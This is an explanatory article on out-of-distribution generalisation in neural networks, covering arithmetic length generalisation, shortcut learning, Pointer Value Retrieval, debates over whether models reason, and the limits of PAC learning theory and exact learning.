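# Out-of-distribution generalisation as a test of reasoning in neural networks, and whether it calls for a new learning theory

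## What it means to generalise outside the training distribution

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to perform well on inputs that come from a different source than the examples it learned from. Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. The program generalises within its training distribution when it translates other UN documents, but has to generalise outside it when members of the public send in requests with more colloquial sentences and different words. Engineers care about the difference because systems in use rarely receive the same mix of inputs as in training. Researchers also use OOD generalisation to test whether neural networks reason. Some want a new theory of learning because the standard mathematical theory covers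 little of OOD generalisation.

### A network that learns to add

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A network used for addition, for example, can take the digits of two whole numbers and compute a probability for each possible digit in each place of the sum. The parameters start out random, so the first answers are useless. During training, a formula called the loss compares the network's output with the correct sum and expresses the error as one number, which is large when the network gave the right digits a low probability. An optimisation procedure then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples.

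Jelassi, Wu and colleagues ran this experiment on numbers of up to five digits in *Length Generalization in Arithmetic Transformers* (2023). In each training example, the first number came from a fixed list of 5,000 values and the second could be any number below 100,000. Every network design they tried scored 100% on five-digit sums when tested on freshly generated pairs. The training examples could cover at most one in twenty of the ten billion possible pairs, so the networks cannot have scored this well by memorising answers.

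The training distribution is the process that generates the training examples and so determines how probable each one is. A test is in-distribution when its examples come from the same process, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. In most projects, researchers don't specify this process. They collect data, set aside a random part and test on it. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) trace this practice back decades in natural language processing (NLP) in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*.

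In symbols, let $P$ be the training distribution, $h$ the network and $\ell$ the loss. The expected loss on a new example is

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(h(x),y)],$$

where $x$ is an input and $y$ its correct answer. A held-out test estimates this quantity, and the guarantees of standard learning theory concern it alone. Put another distribution $Q$ in place of $P$ and the result is the OOD loss. A network generalises from $P$ to $Q$, in the definition that Hashemi, Teska and colleagues (2025), in *Tropical Attention*, adopt, when $R_Q(h)$ stays comparable to $R_P(h)$.

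Where to draw the line is partly a matter of choice. In the addition experiment, most first numbers in the five-digit test were not on the list of 5,000, so a strict reader could call even that test OOD. Jelassi and colleagues count it as in-distribution, which is reasonable if one regards the list as a sample of all numbers of that size. *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* (Geisa, Mehta and colleagues, 2021) criticised the literature for a larger confusion over whether OOD learning means coping with any new task that might come up or with one specified in advance.

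### Rare inputs and inputs that could never occur

For simplicity, assume from here on that both numbers are drawn uniformly from 0 to 99,999. A test made up only of sums of two single-digit numbers is OOD, because such a sum appears in training only about once in a hundred million examples. A sum of two six-digit numbers would never appear, however long training lasted.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs it can produce. For continuous inputs, Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define it exactly as the set of points for which every surrounding region, however small, has positive probability. Single-digit sums lie inside the training support and six-digit sums lie outside it.

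When the training support covers the test support, importance weighting can in principle correct for the difference between the two distributions. It multiplies the loss on each training example by the ratio of the example's test probability to its training probability. In the example above, a single-digit sum gets a weight of a hundred million, which exactly makes up for its rarity, though a real training run might contain no such sum to weight. For six-digit sums the method fails even in principle, because they lie outside the training support and there are no examples to weight. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proves that in such cases the weighted training loss is always lower than the true test loss, because it leaves out everything beyond the training support.

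Training data alone cannot determine the right answer outside the training distribution. Suppose a network is trained to add numbers of at most five digits. One rule adds any two numbers, while another adds them only if both have at most five digits and otherwise returns zero. Only the first rule is addition, but the two agree on every training example. Zhao (2026) proves the general case in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. If two rules agree on the training support but disagree on some region that the test can reach, a learner that sees only training data must produce the same network in both cases, and that network is wrong in that region for at least one of the rules. Arjovsky concludes that OOD generalisation is unsolvable without assumptions about the task.

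In all of this, the rule that links a question to its answer stays the same and only the choice of questions changes. Researchers call this covariate shift. The rule can also change, although tests of addition keep it fixed. For example, if the plus sign began to mean addition in base eight, 7 + 1 would equal 10. Zhao calls a change in the rule concept shift, whereas Hupkes and colleagues call it label shift, a term Zhao uses for something else.

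### Five ways to change the test

Even with the rule fixed, a tester can leave the training distribution in quite different directions.

| Change | Training contains | Test contains |
|---|---|---|
| Longer inputs | numbers of up to five digits | 604,118 + 275,330 |
| New combinations of known operations | sums, and separately products | (312 + 45) × 6 |
| Withheld values | no number from 40,000 to 49,999 | 43,120 + 208 |
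| New wording or layout | 49+07 | 049+007 |
| More steps | carries that run through at most two columns | 55,555 + 44,445, where a carry runs through all five |

Length generalisation is success on inputs longer than those in training. The experimenter chooses the cut-off. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026), for example, trains on binary numbers with fewer than 20 digits and tests on those with 20 to 60. Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of learned elements. Hupkes and colleagues define it as recombining those elements to map new inputs made from them to the correct output.

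Hashemi and colleagues distinguish longer lists of numbers from lists that contain larger numbers, which is easy to do for a task such as sorting. In written addition, larger numbers soon have more digits, so the input also gets longer. A cleaner way to test unseen values in addition is to withhold a band from the middle of the range, as in the table.

A change of layout that looks trivial to a person can make a network fail. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained a tiny network on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, each written with two digits. It got 92% of them right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra leading zero, accuracy fell to 0.08%, even though the numbers and the arithmetic were unchanged.

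Shintani's experiment also shows how a random hold-out can mislead. Adding two numbers on paper takes only 200 column rules, one for each ordered pair of digits with or without a carry. Shintani wrote a simple program that collects the column rules in the training examples and applies them to the test. The program scored 100% when a random fifth of the two-digit sums was held out, because the remaining sums contained every rule. It scored zero when Shintani instead withheld certain pairs of final digits, or all sums with sustained carrying. All of these tests use sums that were absent from training, but the random one can be solved by recombining rules from the training examples.

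### Shortcuts and inductive bias

A shortcut is a pattern that gives right answers on the training distribution without being the intended rule. The five-digit adder could learn one. When two numbers of at most five digits are added, the sixth digit of the answer, counting from the right, is 1 if the fifth column produces a carry and absent otherwise. A network can therefore treat the sixth digit as only a sign of that carry and make no mistakes in training. But in 604,118 + 275,330 the sixth digit should be 8, and the shortcut can only give a 1 or leave the place empty.

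Shintani found the same pattern in the smaller setting, once the network had also seen the three-digit layout. On genuine three-digit sums, it strongly favoured the carry signal over the correct hundreds digit. Extra training examples that targeted this confusion reversed the preference, while the same number of repeated examples did not. Even after this correction, the network got only 2.5% to 4.5% of the three-digit sums entirely right, because other errors remained.

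Many shortcuts match the answer less perfectly than this one. Zhao describes a task in which one feature always determines the answer and another matches the answer most of the time. If the second feature is easier to learn and matches the answer equally often in every source of training data, nothing in the data marks it as unreliable.

So the learner needs something besides the data, called an inductive bias, to favour one rule over others that fit equally well. The bias can be an explicit assumption. When Shintani gave the rule-collecting program the assumption that the order of two digits doesn't affect their sum, its score on the withheld final-digit pairs rose from zero to 85%. In a neural network the bias is harder to see, because it comes from the network's design and the way the training procedure searches.

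Jelassi and colleagues exposed it by changing one part of the design. Their networks were transformers, the design used in current language models. A transformer processes all the symbols of an input together, using a mechanism called attention to combine information from different symbols. It therefore needs some indication of each symbol's position. One common method labels every symbol with its absolute position in the sequence, and another encodes how far apart two symbols are.

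A standard transformer with absolute positions and a version with one form of relative position both scored 100% on five-digit sums. On six-digit sums, the absolute version scored 1.8% and the relative version 100%. It still scored 97.2% at fifteen digits, but only 21.3% at twenty. Jelassi and colleagues explain that with absolute positions the network has to learn addition separately for each place, and its training included no digits in the sixth.

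A stronger inductive bias lets networks generalise further. *Position Coupling* (2024) gives digits of the same place value a shared position, so that units line up with units and tens with tens. Networks trained this way on numbers of one to ten digits could add numbers of up to 70 digits, and those trained on one to thirty digits could add numbers of up to 200. Designing this bias required knowing how addition works. Other training data can also help. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), a network trained only on addition struggled beyond its training length, but managed longer sums when it also trained on related tasks with longer inputs.

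### From the adder to language models

A language model is a network, usually a transformer, that predicts the next word or fragment of a word in a text. It writes by adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. It learns mostly from pretraining on an enormous body of existing text, where the loss is low if the model gave a high probability to the word that actually followed. That text includes many examples of addition, scattered among recipes, novels and program code, but nobody sets addition as a task.

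Zhao points out that predicting text is a different goal from answering well. Developers therefore train the model further, often by reinforcement learning. The model writes whole answers, a person or an automatic check judges them, and training makes the better ones more probable. For a sum, the check can simply compare the final number with the correct one. Unlike in pretraining, the model learns from text it has written itself, so its training examples change as it changes.

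A chain of thought is the text a model writes between the question and its answer. To add 48,213 and 907, for example, the model might go through the columns one by one and note each carry. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers.

### Known and unknown training distributions

The training distribution for Shintani's network is a list of 10,000 sums, so anyone can check whether a test lies outside it by looking at the list. The same is true of the five-digit adder, though its list is longer.

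When a large language model is asked to add two particular 30-digit numbers, that pair is almost certainly absent from its training data. Jelassi and colleagues remark that integers of 15 digits or more almost never appear in print. But the internet also holds school explanations of column addition, worked examples and programs that handle numbers of any length, and it is hard to know how much of this the training data included. The notion of support is little help here, because any string of digits has some minute chance of turning up on a web page. Taken literally, the definition puts nearly every question inside the support. When researchers call a question OOD for such a model, they usually mean, more loosely, that the training data held few or no examples much like it.

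Zhao writes the pretraining distribution as a weighted mixture, $P_{\text{pre}} = \sum_j \alpha_j P_j$, with one term for each source of text, and adds that the mixture is usually opaque and uncontrolled. A model may look robust only because the test resembles something in its training data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) likewise notes that the boundary between in-distribution and OOD has become blurry for models trained on text from across the web. Hupkes and colleagues use the term "assumed shift" for studies that assume, without checking, that training and test data differ. Sometimes the researchers could not check. BIG-bench, a collection of language-model tests, includes several tasks meant to measure generalisation, for example, but the training data of the models it examined were not public.

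One way around the problem is to train a small model from scratch instead of using a large one. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by another language model. The stories should contain almost no spelling mistakes, so the experimenters have good reason to believe that typos are new to the network, which reads the text letter by letter. They then control the size of the shift by choosing what percentage of the words in the test contain a typo.

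## Why success on unfamiliar inputs is taken as evidence of reasoning

Researchers take this trouble over what a network has and hasn't seen because a right answer on a familiar input may come either from the intended rule or from a shortcut. An unfamiliar input can separate the two explanations:

1. A rule gives the right answer on every input that meets its conditions, whether or not the input resembles the training examples.
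2. A shortcut gives the right answer only where its pattern holds.
3. On some inputs outside the training distribution the pattern fails, so the shortcut and the rule give different answers.
4. A model's answers on those inputs therefore show which of the two it uses.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. A network could tell them apart by shape, by location or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on more pictures from the same source cannot show which method it uses. When the experimenters removed the link between shape and location, the network did no better than random guessing, so it had been relying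 on location rather than shape.

Even if a system uses the rule, concluding that it reasons requires a further assumption. A pocket calculator applies the rule of addition to any numbers that fit its display, and few people would say it reasons. The argument is more persuasive for a system that had to learn the rule from examples.

### From systematicity to withheld puzzles

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and cognitive architecture*, made an early form of this argument against the neural networks of their day. They started from systematicity, the fact that people who can think one thought can also think others with related content. A native English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone who learned English by memorising a phrase book might know only one of the two. Fodor and Pylyshyn explained this by saying that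 the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts, as a sentence is built from words. In their view, networks only picked up statistical associations, and nothing in their design ensured that a network that learned one sentence would also understand the other.

This was an argument about design, but it suggests training a network on some combinations and testing it on others. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls showing in 1998 that the networks of the time failed at simple mathematics and sentence prediction outside their training distribution. In 1999 he reported that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in a way that standard networks could not.

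Santoro, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks*, tested networks on puzzles modelled on IQ tests, in which the solver has to work out how shapes change along a row. In one design, the training puzzles contained progressions only in the colour of lines, and the test puzzles had progressions in the size of shapes. The researchers wrote that a good score would be evidence that a model can infer and apply the abstract notion of a progression. Across the various tests, the networks did well on unfamiliar combinations of known relations and attributes, but much worse when values fell outside the training range, for example on light objects after training on dark ones.

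In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) considers it still debatable how well deep learning captures systematic thought, but argues that the "statistical modelling" Fodor and Pylyshyn dismissed has turned out to be very powerful.

### Pointer Value Retrieval, worked by hand

In *Pointer Value Retrieval*, Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) designed a task in which one part of the input determines where to look for the answer. In the picture version, the input is a two-by-two grid of handwritten digits, and the top-left digit is the pointer. The answer is the top-right digit if the pointer is 0 to 3, the bottom-left digit if it is 4 to 6, and the bottom-right digit if it is 7 to 9.

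The experimenters then withheld certain digits from certain places. In training, 1, 2 and 3 never appeared at the top right, 4, 5 and 6 never at the bottom left, and 7, 8, 9 and 0 never at the bottom right. The test grids had only those digits in those places. Three grids that fit the design show how this works:

| Grid | Pointer | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
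| Training | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Training | 6 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Test | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2 |

Someone who has worked out the rule reads the pointer 0 in the test grid, looks at the top right and answers 2. Pointer 0 and answer 2 both appeared in training, but never together. In the training grids, the answer is never 1, 2 or 3 when the pointer is 0 to 3, so a network can learn to rule those answers out as a shortcut. In every test grid with one of these pointers, the correct answer is 1, 2 or 3, so a network that relies on the shortcut will do worse than one that guesses.

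Two standard image-recognition networks reached 100% on the training grids and fell below chance on the withheld ones. When nothing was withheld, both scored 100% on new grids. Zhang and colleagues also examined three test grids with pointer 0 and found that the network gave very low scores to the answers 1, 2 and 3. They concluded that it had learned a real pattern in the training data instead of the pointer rule.

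But the same result could come from a network that follows the pointer to the right picture and then discounts the digit there, because that digit had never been the answer for that pointer. Such a network would fail despite having learned much of the rule.

In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) made the task small enough that they could calculate the error. The input is four numbers, each either 1 or −1, and $x_1$ is the pointer. The answer is $x_2x_3$ if $x_1 = 1$, and $x_3x_4$ if $x_1 = -1$.

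Suppose $x_2$ equals 1 in every training example. Then $x_2x_3$ equals $x_3$, so a simpler formula fits the training data perfectly. It gives $x_3$ if $x_1 = 1$ and, as before, $x_3x_4$ if $x_1 = -1$. This formula is wrong whenever $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$, which is a quarter of all possible inputs. In experiments with transformers and other designs, Abbe and colleagues found that networks tend towards formulas of this kind, which multiply as few variables together as possible. They proved that simple linear models have this tendency.

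The simpler formula is consistent with all the training data. Abbe and colleagues suggest that a learner with a different inductive bias, towards the shortest description, might prefer the full rule, because that rule multiplies two neighbouring numbers in both cases. Failure on withheld values therefore partly reflects which kind of simplicity a network favours. Geirhos and colleagues likewise say that which solution counts as the intended one depends on the observer.

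### From failure to "it does not reason"

Psychologists distinguish competence from performance, so they are careful about drawing conclusions from failure. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely behaviour meets it in an experiment. For example, a student may fail an exam out of nerves despite knowing the material, or pass by cheating without knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely to discount successes.

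People soon get lost in nested sentences such as "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit escaped". Fodor and Pylyshyn still credited people with a general grasp of grammar, partly because they do better with more time or with pencil and paper. A chain of thought gives a language model similar help. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the same model can go from failing a question to answering it correctly just because it has room to write more.

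The format of a test can also hide an ability. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) compared more and less demanding ways of testing the same abilities, including analogical reasoning and judgements of grammar. In a grammar test, for example, an experimenter can ask the model which of two sentences is better, or make the test less demanding by checking which one the model gives the higher probability. Models scored lower on the more demanding versions, and the gap was widest for models with fewer parameters and less training data.

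Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments on addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. A network can already contain a general method for such sums while memorised answers interfere with it, and its test score improves once training has removed those answers. The grid network may similarly have followed the pointer and then suppressed what it found.

The comparison with human error became a public dispute after *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs it takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 255 for eight discs and 1,023 for ten. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, an essay published that June, argues that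 by the study's logic the essay's own author could not reason either, since the author would expect to make mistakes writing out 1,023 moves by hand and would write a short program instead.

Marcus concedes that many people fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but says people invented computers to do long, tedious tasks reliably. Marcus adds that people often fail because they lack memory, whereas a machine has gigabytes of it. Unreliability is a good reason not to trust a model with long calculations, but it is weaker evidence that the model can't reason, because the same standard would rule out the people who fail with eight discs. Marcus is also only partly right about memory, because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time. According to *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, the 32,767 moves needed for 15 discs exceeded that limit for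 every model in the study.

Neither side gives measured error rates for people, and a fair comparison would also require people and models to be tested under the same conditions. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed language models on nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence.

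These excuses apply to some tests more than others. In Pointer Value Retrieval, the withheld grids have the same size and format as the training grids and require the same number of steps. Length and layout can't explain a below-chance score on them, so this failure is more informative than one on a thousand-move puzzle.

### From success to "it reasons"

A success rules out only the shortcuts that would have failed the test. In the example of the stars and moons, a network that counts white pixels would fail a test with shapes of random sizes, but a network that goes by location would pass. Animal researchers have the same problem. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by telling apart subtle shades of colour. The rats were smelling the different paints, and they could no longer tell the colours apart once the researchers controlled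 for odour.

Zhang and colleagues met this difficulty in a second version of their task, which uses a row of eleven digits. The first digit is again the pointer, but it now points to the start of a window of neighbouring digits. The answer is the last digit of their sum. If the window contains 4 and 9, for example, the answer is 3.

Zhang and colleagues' best network design eventually scored 100% on new rows. But it needed about fifty training examples for every possible combination of pointer and window, so it might have memorised all the combinations. To check, the researchers withheld some windows from training and tested the networks only on those. They withheld up to two of the two-digit windows (01 and 10) and up to six of the three-digit windows (the orderings of 0, 1 and 2). The networks scored 100%, excluding runs in which training had failed. Zhang and colleagues took this as a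 strong sign that the networks were learning to reason.

The result rules out a plain table of memorised windows. But the gap in the training data was small. The data still included at least 98 of the 100 possible two-digit windows and at least 994 of the 1,000 three-digit windows. Every digit still appeared in every place within a window, whereas the grid networks' training data never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right. A network might fill such a small gap using regularities in the windows around it, and the experiment doesn't show how large a gap it could fill.

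Judging how far a test lies from the training data is even harder with large language models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible sources of a high score on a difficult benchmark: real reasoning, training on material close to the benchmark, and more computation while answering. A total score alone cannot distinguish between them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that a single success or failure does not settle whether a model has a capacity.

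A standard for success can also be too strict. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a method unlike the human one cannot be general. They agree that memorising a giant table of sums is not competence at addition, because the table is useless for a new sum. But they argue that a network that had learned a general method would be competent, even if no person adds that way.

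### What should count as a pass

Critics of these tests often disagree about what reasoning is. In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) propose defining reasoning ability as a kind of OOD generalisation called Complexity OoD. A model has this ability if it maintains its performance on problems that need more complex solutions than any problem in training. For instance, a model trained to read short Roman numerals such as IV and XX might be tested on LXXXIX, which takes more operations to decode.

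To make this exact, they use a measure from the theory of computation called Kolmogorov complexity. For a question $x$ with solution $y$, it is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$:

$$K(y \mid x) = \min\{|q| : U(x,q) = y\},$$

where $U$ is a universal computer, $q$ is a program and $|q|$ is its length. A test problem is Complexity OoD in this sense if its $K(y \mid x)$ is greater than that of every training example. They also define a version for inputs that are themselves richer, such as crowded pictures, based on the shortest program that produces the input.

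Complexity OoD differs from length generalisation because a long input, such as a row of identical letters, can be easier than a short logic puzzle. It also differs from recombining familiar parts because the solutions may grow without limit. Samiei and colleagues therefore argue that more training data can never be enough, since someone can always pose a problem more complex than any in the data.

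No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Samiei and colleagues suggest counting the steps in a solution in practice. A school mathematics problem that takes eight operations is then more complex than one that takes two. But the step count and the formula can give different results. One short program adds numbers of any length, so $K(y \mid x)$ for a sum can never exceed the length of that program, however many digits the numbers have. Longer sums therefore soon stop being more complex under the formula, even though they keep taking more steps. The step count is closer to what Samiei and colleagues describe in words, and experimenters can measure it.

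In 2019, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed a different standard. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. This shifts attention from the final score to the knowledge and practice needed to reach it.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports the views of three researchers. Tal Linzen, of New York University and Google, wants a system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wants the right answer for the right reason, because otherwise people can't know when to trust the system. She allows that the reason matters less for some purposes, such as predicting protein structures, where a system can be useful even if nobody understands how it works. Sébastien Bubeck of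 OpenAI would rather discuss what the models can do than why they can do it.

These standards give different verdicts on the same result. Suppose a network did get every withheld grid in Pointer Value Retrieval right:

| Standard | Would a perfect score on the withheld grids count? |
|---|---|
| Complexity OoD | No, because the test grids need no more steps than the training grids |
| Chollet | It depends on how many training examples the network needed and what was built into it |
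| Linzen | In part, though the network would have to be as reliable on other kinds of unfamiliar grid |
| Mitchell | Only with evidence of how the network found its answers |

### The dispute over the word

Some researchers think the word "reasoning" itself does harm. In 1976, according to Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics". He argued that a programmer who names the main part of a program UNDERSTAND assumes what still has to be shown, and may mislead himself and others. McDermott advised calling it something like G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it did some part of understanding.

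Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University applies the same criticism to reasoning models. He accepts that they work, but thinks they do something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls "approximate retrieval" from their training data. He also thinks that calling the text they write "thinking" suggests an explanation that nobody has established, and some studies of chains of thought support this caution. Bubeck, by contrast, says that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would.

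Mitchell prefers to compare AI to an "alien intelligence" that works by mechanisms unlike ours. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) introduces Mitchell's proposal to study AI with methods psychologists developed for babies and animals, who also can't explain themselves.

*Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* objects to treating reasoning as something a system either has or lacks. People catch balls without solving equations, and mathematicians work largely by intuition. On this view, a learner may first memorise single cases, then find shallow rules of thumb, and later deeper ones that apply more widely. It would then be more useful to measure how far a model's rules of thumb carry over to new problems than to ask whether it reasons at all.

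## What standard learning theory guarantees, and where it stops

Learning theory can give guarantees about how often a learned rule will be right on new problems, provided they come from the training distribution. The standard framework is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and Valiant in 1984. A learner receives random examples from an unknown distribution and picks a rule, such as one that decides whether a medical scan shows an abnormality. With high probability, the rule's error on future examples from the same distribution should be close to that of the best rule in a chosen set.

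### The classical bound

For example, a learner might read two 20-digit binary numbers and have to decide whether the left one is at least as large as the right one. It chooses among linear classifiers, which multiply each of the 40 digits by a weight, add up the results and answer yes if the total reaches a threshold. One of these classifiers solves the task by weighting each digit on the left by its place value (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and each digit on the right by minus its place value. The total is then the left number minus the right one, so a threshold of zero always gives the correct answer.

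Suppose the learner returns any rule in its set that makes no mistakes on the training examples. Schapire and Noarov (2019), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes from Princeton University, prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ every such rule $h$ satisfies

$$R_P(h) \le C\,\frac{d\ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $R_P(h)$ is the share of new examples from the training distribution $P$ that the rule $h$ gets wrong, and $n$ is the number of training examples. $\delta$ is the chance one is willing to accept of drawing an untypical training sample. $C$ is the same constant for every task.

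The VC dimension $d$ measures how flexible the set of rules is. It is the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Sorrell (2026), in *VC Dimension and PAC Learnability*, uses the example of rules that answer yes to every number at or above some cut-off. A single number can get either answer, depending on the cut-off. With two numbers, no cut-off gives yes to the smaller and no to the larger, so the VC dimension is 1. For linear classifiers it is one more than the number of values in each input, so it is 41 for the comparison task. A high VC dimension weakens the bound, because a flexible set of rules can fit a sample without capturing the pattern behind it.

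Schapire and Noarov's proof also gives explicit constants. After 100,000 random examples, the learner has seen fewer than one in ten million of the possible pairs of numbers, yet with 99% probability its error is at most about 1.1%. After a million examples, the bound falls to about 0.14%.

Later work has improved this only slightly. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, Hanneke (2015) removed the remaining logarithmic factor with a specially designed learner. According to *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024), a learner that must return a rule from the original set cannot in general do better than the classical rate. If no rule in the set is perfect, halving the gap to the best rule takes about four times as many examples, instead of about twice as many.

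### Where the proof needs a single distribution

The proof has to rule out a bad rule that fits every training example by luck despite its high true error. To illustrate, we use 100,000 training examples and call a rule bad if its true error is above 1.2%.

1. Imagine a second sample of 100,000 examples from the same distribution. A bad rule would make around 1,200 mistakes on it or more, and almost certainly at least 600.
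2. Shuffle the two samples together and deal them out again into two halves. All 200,000 examples come from the same distribution, so this doesn't change the probability of any outcome.
3. If a rule makes at least 600 mistakes in the whole pool, the chance that all of them land in the second half is at most $2^{-600}$.
4. Count the rules, treating two as the same if they give the same answers on the whole pool. A set with VC dimension 41 can produce fewer than $2^{562}$ patterns of answers on 200,000 inputs, out of $2^{200{,}000}$ conceivable ones.
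5. Multiply the two numbers, and double the result to allow for the "almost certainly" in step 1. The chance that any bad rule fits the training sample is below $2^{-37}$, or less than one in a hundred billion.

The shuffling argument works only if both samples come from the same distribution. The earlier rule adds numbers of up to five digits correctly and returns zero for anything longer. If the training sample contains five-digit sums and the second sample contains six-digit sums, all of the rule's mistakes fall in the second sample because the two distributions differ. Shuffling would spread the mistakes over both halves, so the small probability in step 3 does not apply to the original arrangement.

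Nothing else in the proof depends on what the distribution looks like. Some kinds of input may be so rare that the training sample contains none of them, but they are just as rare in a test drawn from the same distribution, so they hardly affect the average error. Those inputs can be common in a test drawn from another distribution.

Large networks are so flexible that the classical bound is often too loose to be useful, even within the training distribution. Sorrell puts the VC dimension of a common type of network with $W$ weights and $L$ layers at no more than the order of $WL\log W$. For a million weights in ten layers, that is about 200 million, ignoring constant factors, and the classical bound guarantees nothing until there are well over that many examples. Ben-David and colleagues note that deep networks can fit even random answers. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*,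 describe newer bounds that suit deep learning better because they depend on the training procedure or the particular rule it finds. But these bounds usually still assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution, so even a tighter one wouldn't cover six-digit sums.

### Exact learning

Instead of a low average error, one can demand the right answer to every valid input. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, call this goal exact learning, a term they take from work by Dana Angluin in 1988. They want researchers to adopt it for deductive reasoning, where a single wrong step can spoil the conclusion. It replaces the average error with the worst error on any input:

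$$L^*(h) = \sup_x\, \ell(h(x), y_x),$$

where $y_x$ is the correct answer to input $x$, and $\sup_x$ means the largest value over all valid inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, $L^*(h)$ is 0 for a perfect rule and 1 for every other rule.

György and colleagues point out that this is the same as the worst OOD error. In the notation used so far,

$$\sup_Q R_Q(h) = L^*(h),$$

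where $Q$ ranges over all possible test distributions and the correct answers stay fixed. An average can never exceed the worst case, so no test distribution gives an error above $L^*(h)$. And a distribution that always asks the question on which the rule does worst reaches it.

Exact learning is therefore OOD generalisation to every possible test, including tests made up of a single question. Most experimenters ask for much less. An adder that got one of the ten billion five-digit sums wrong would have the worst possible score, because a test could consist of that sum alone. Testing a random sample cannot confirm exactness. Checking the comparison of two 20-digit binary numbers by brute force would require trying all $2^{40}$ inputs, about 1.1 trillion. György and colleagues suggest that researchers may instead find ways to prove a network correct.

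### Telling "at least" from "greater than"

A choice between two nearly identical rules shows how much harder exact learning is. Suppose a learner knows that the correct rule is either "the left number is at least as large as the right" or "the left number is greater than the right". Both are linear classifiers, and they disagree only when the two numbers are equal. With two binary digits per number, they disagree on four of the 16 possible inputs. With $m$ digits, they disagree on $2^m$ of the $2^{2m}$ inputs, a share of $2^{-m}$, which is about one in a million for $m = 20$.

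Let every pair of numbers be equally likely in training. György and colleagues prove a limit that no learner can escape, and their argument works for any two rules that disagree on a share $p$ of the training distribution:

1. The chance that $n$ random examples all miss the inputs on which the rules disagree is $(1-p)^n$, which is at least $1 - np$.
2. If $n$ is less than $1/(2p)$, this chance is more than one half.
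3. Whenever it happens, both rules produce exactly the same training set. The learner has no way of telling them apart, and whatever it returns is wrong for at least one of them.
4. The learner's chances of failing on the first rule and on the second therefore add up to more than one half, so at least one of them is more than a quarter.

For the comparison task, $1/(2p)$ is $2^{m-1}$, which is 524,288 for 20-digit numbers. With fewer random examples than that, every learner fails on one of the two rules with probability at least 1/4.

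All this effort goes into removing an error of about one in a million. With 524,288 examples, the classical bound only guarantees an error below about 0.25%, more than two thousand times as large, so a learner can confuse the two rules and still have an error far below the bound. But it would get every question wrong on a test that used only equal numbers.

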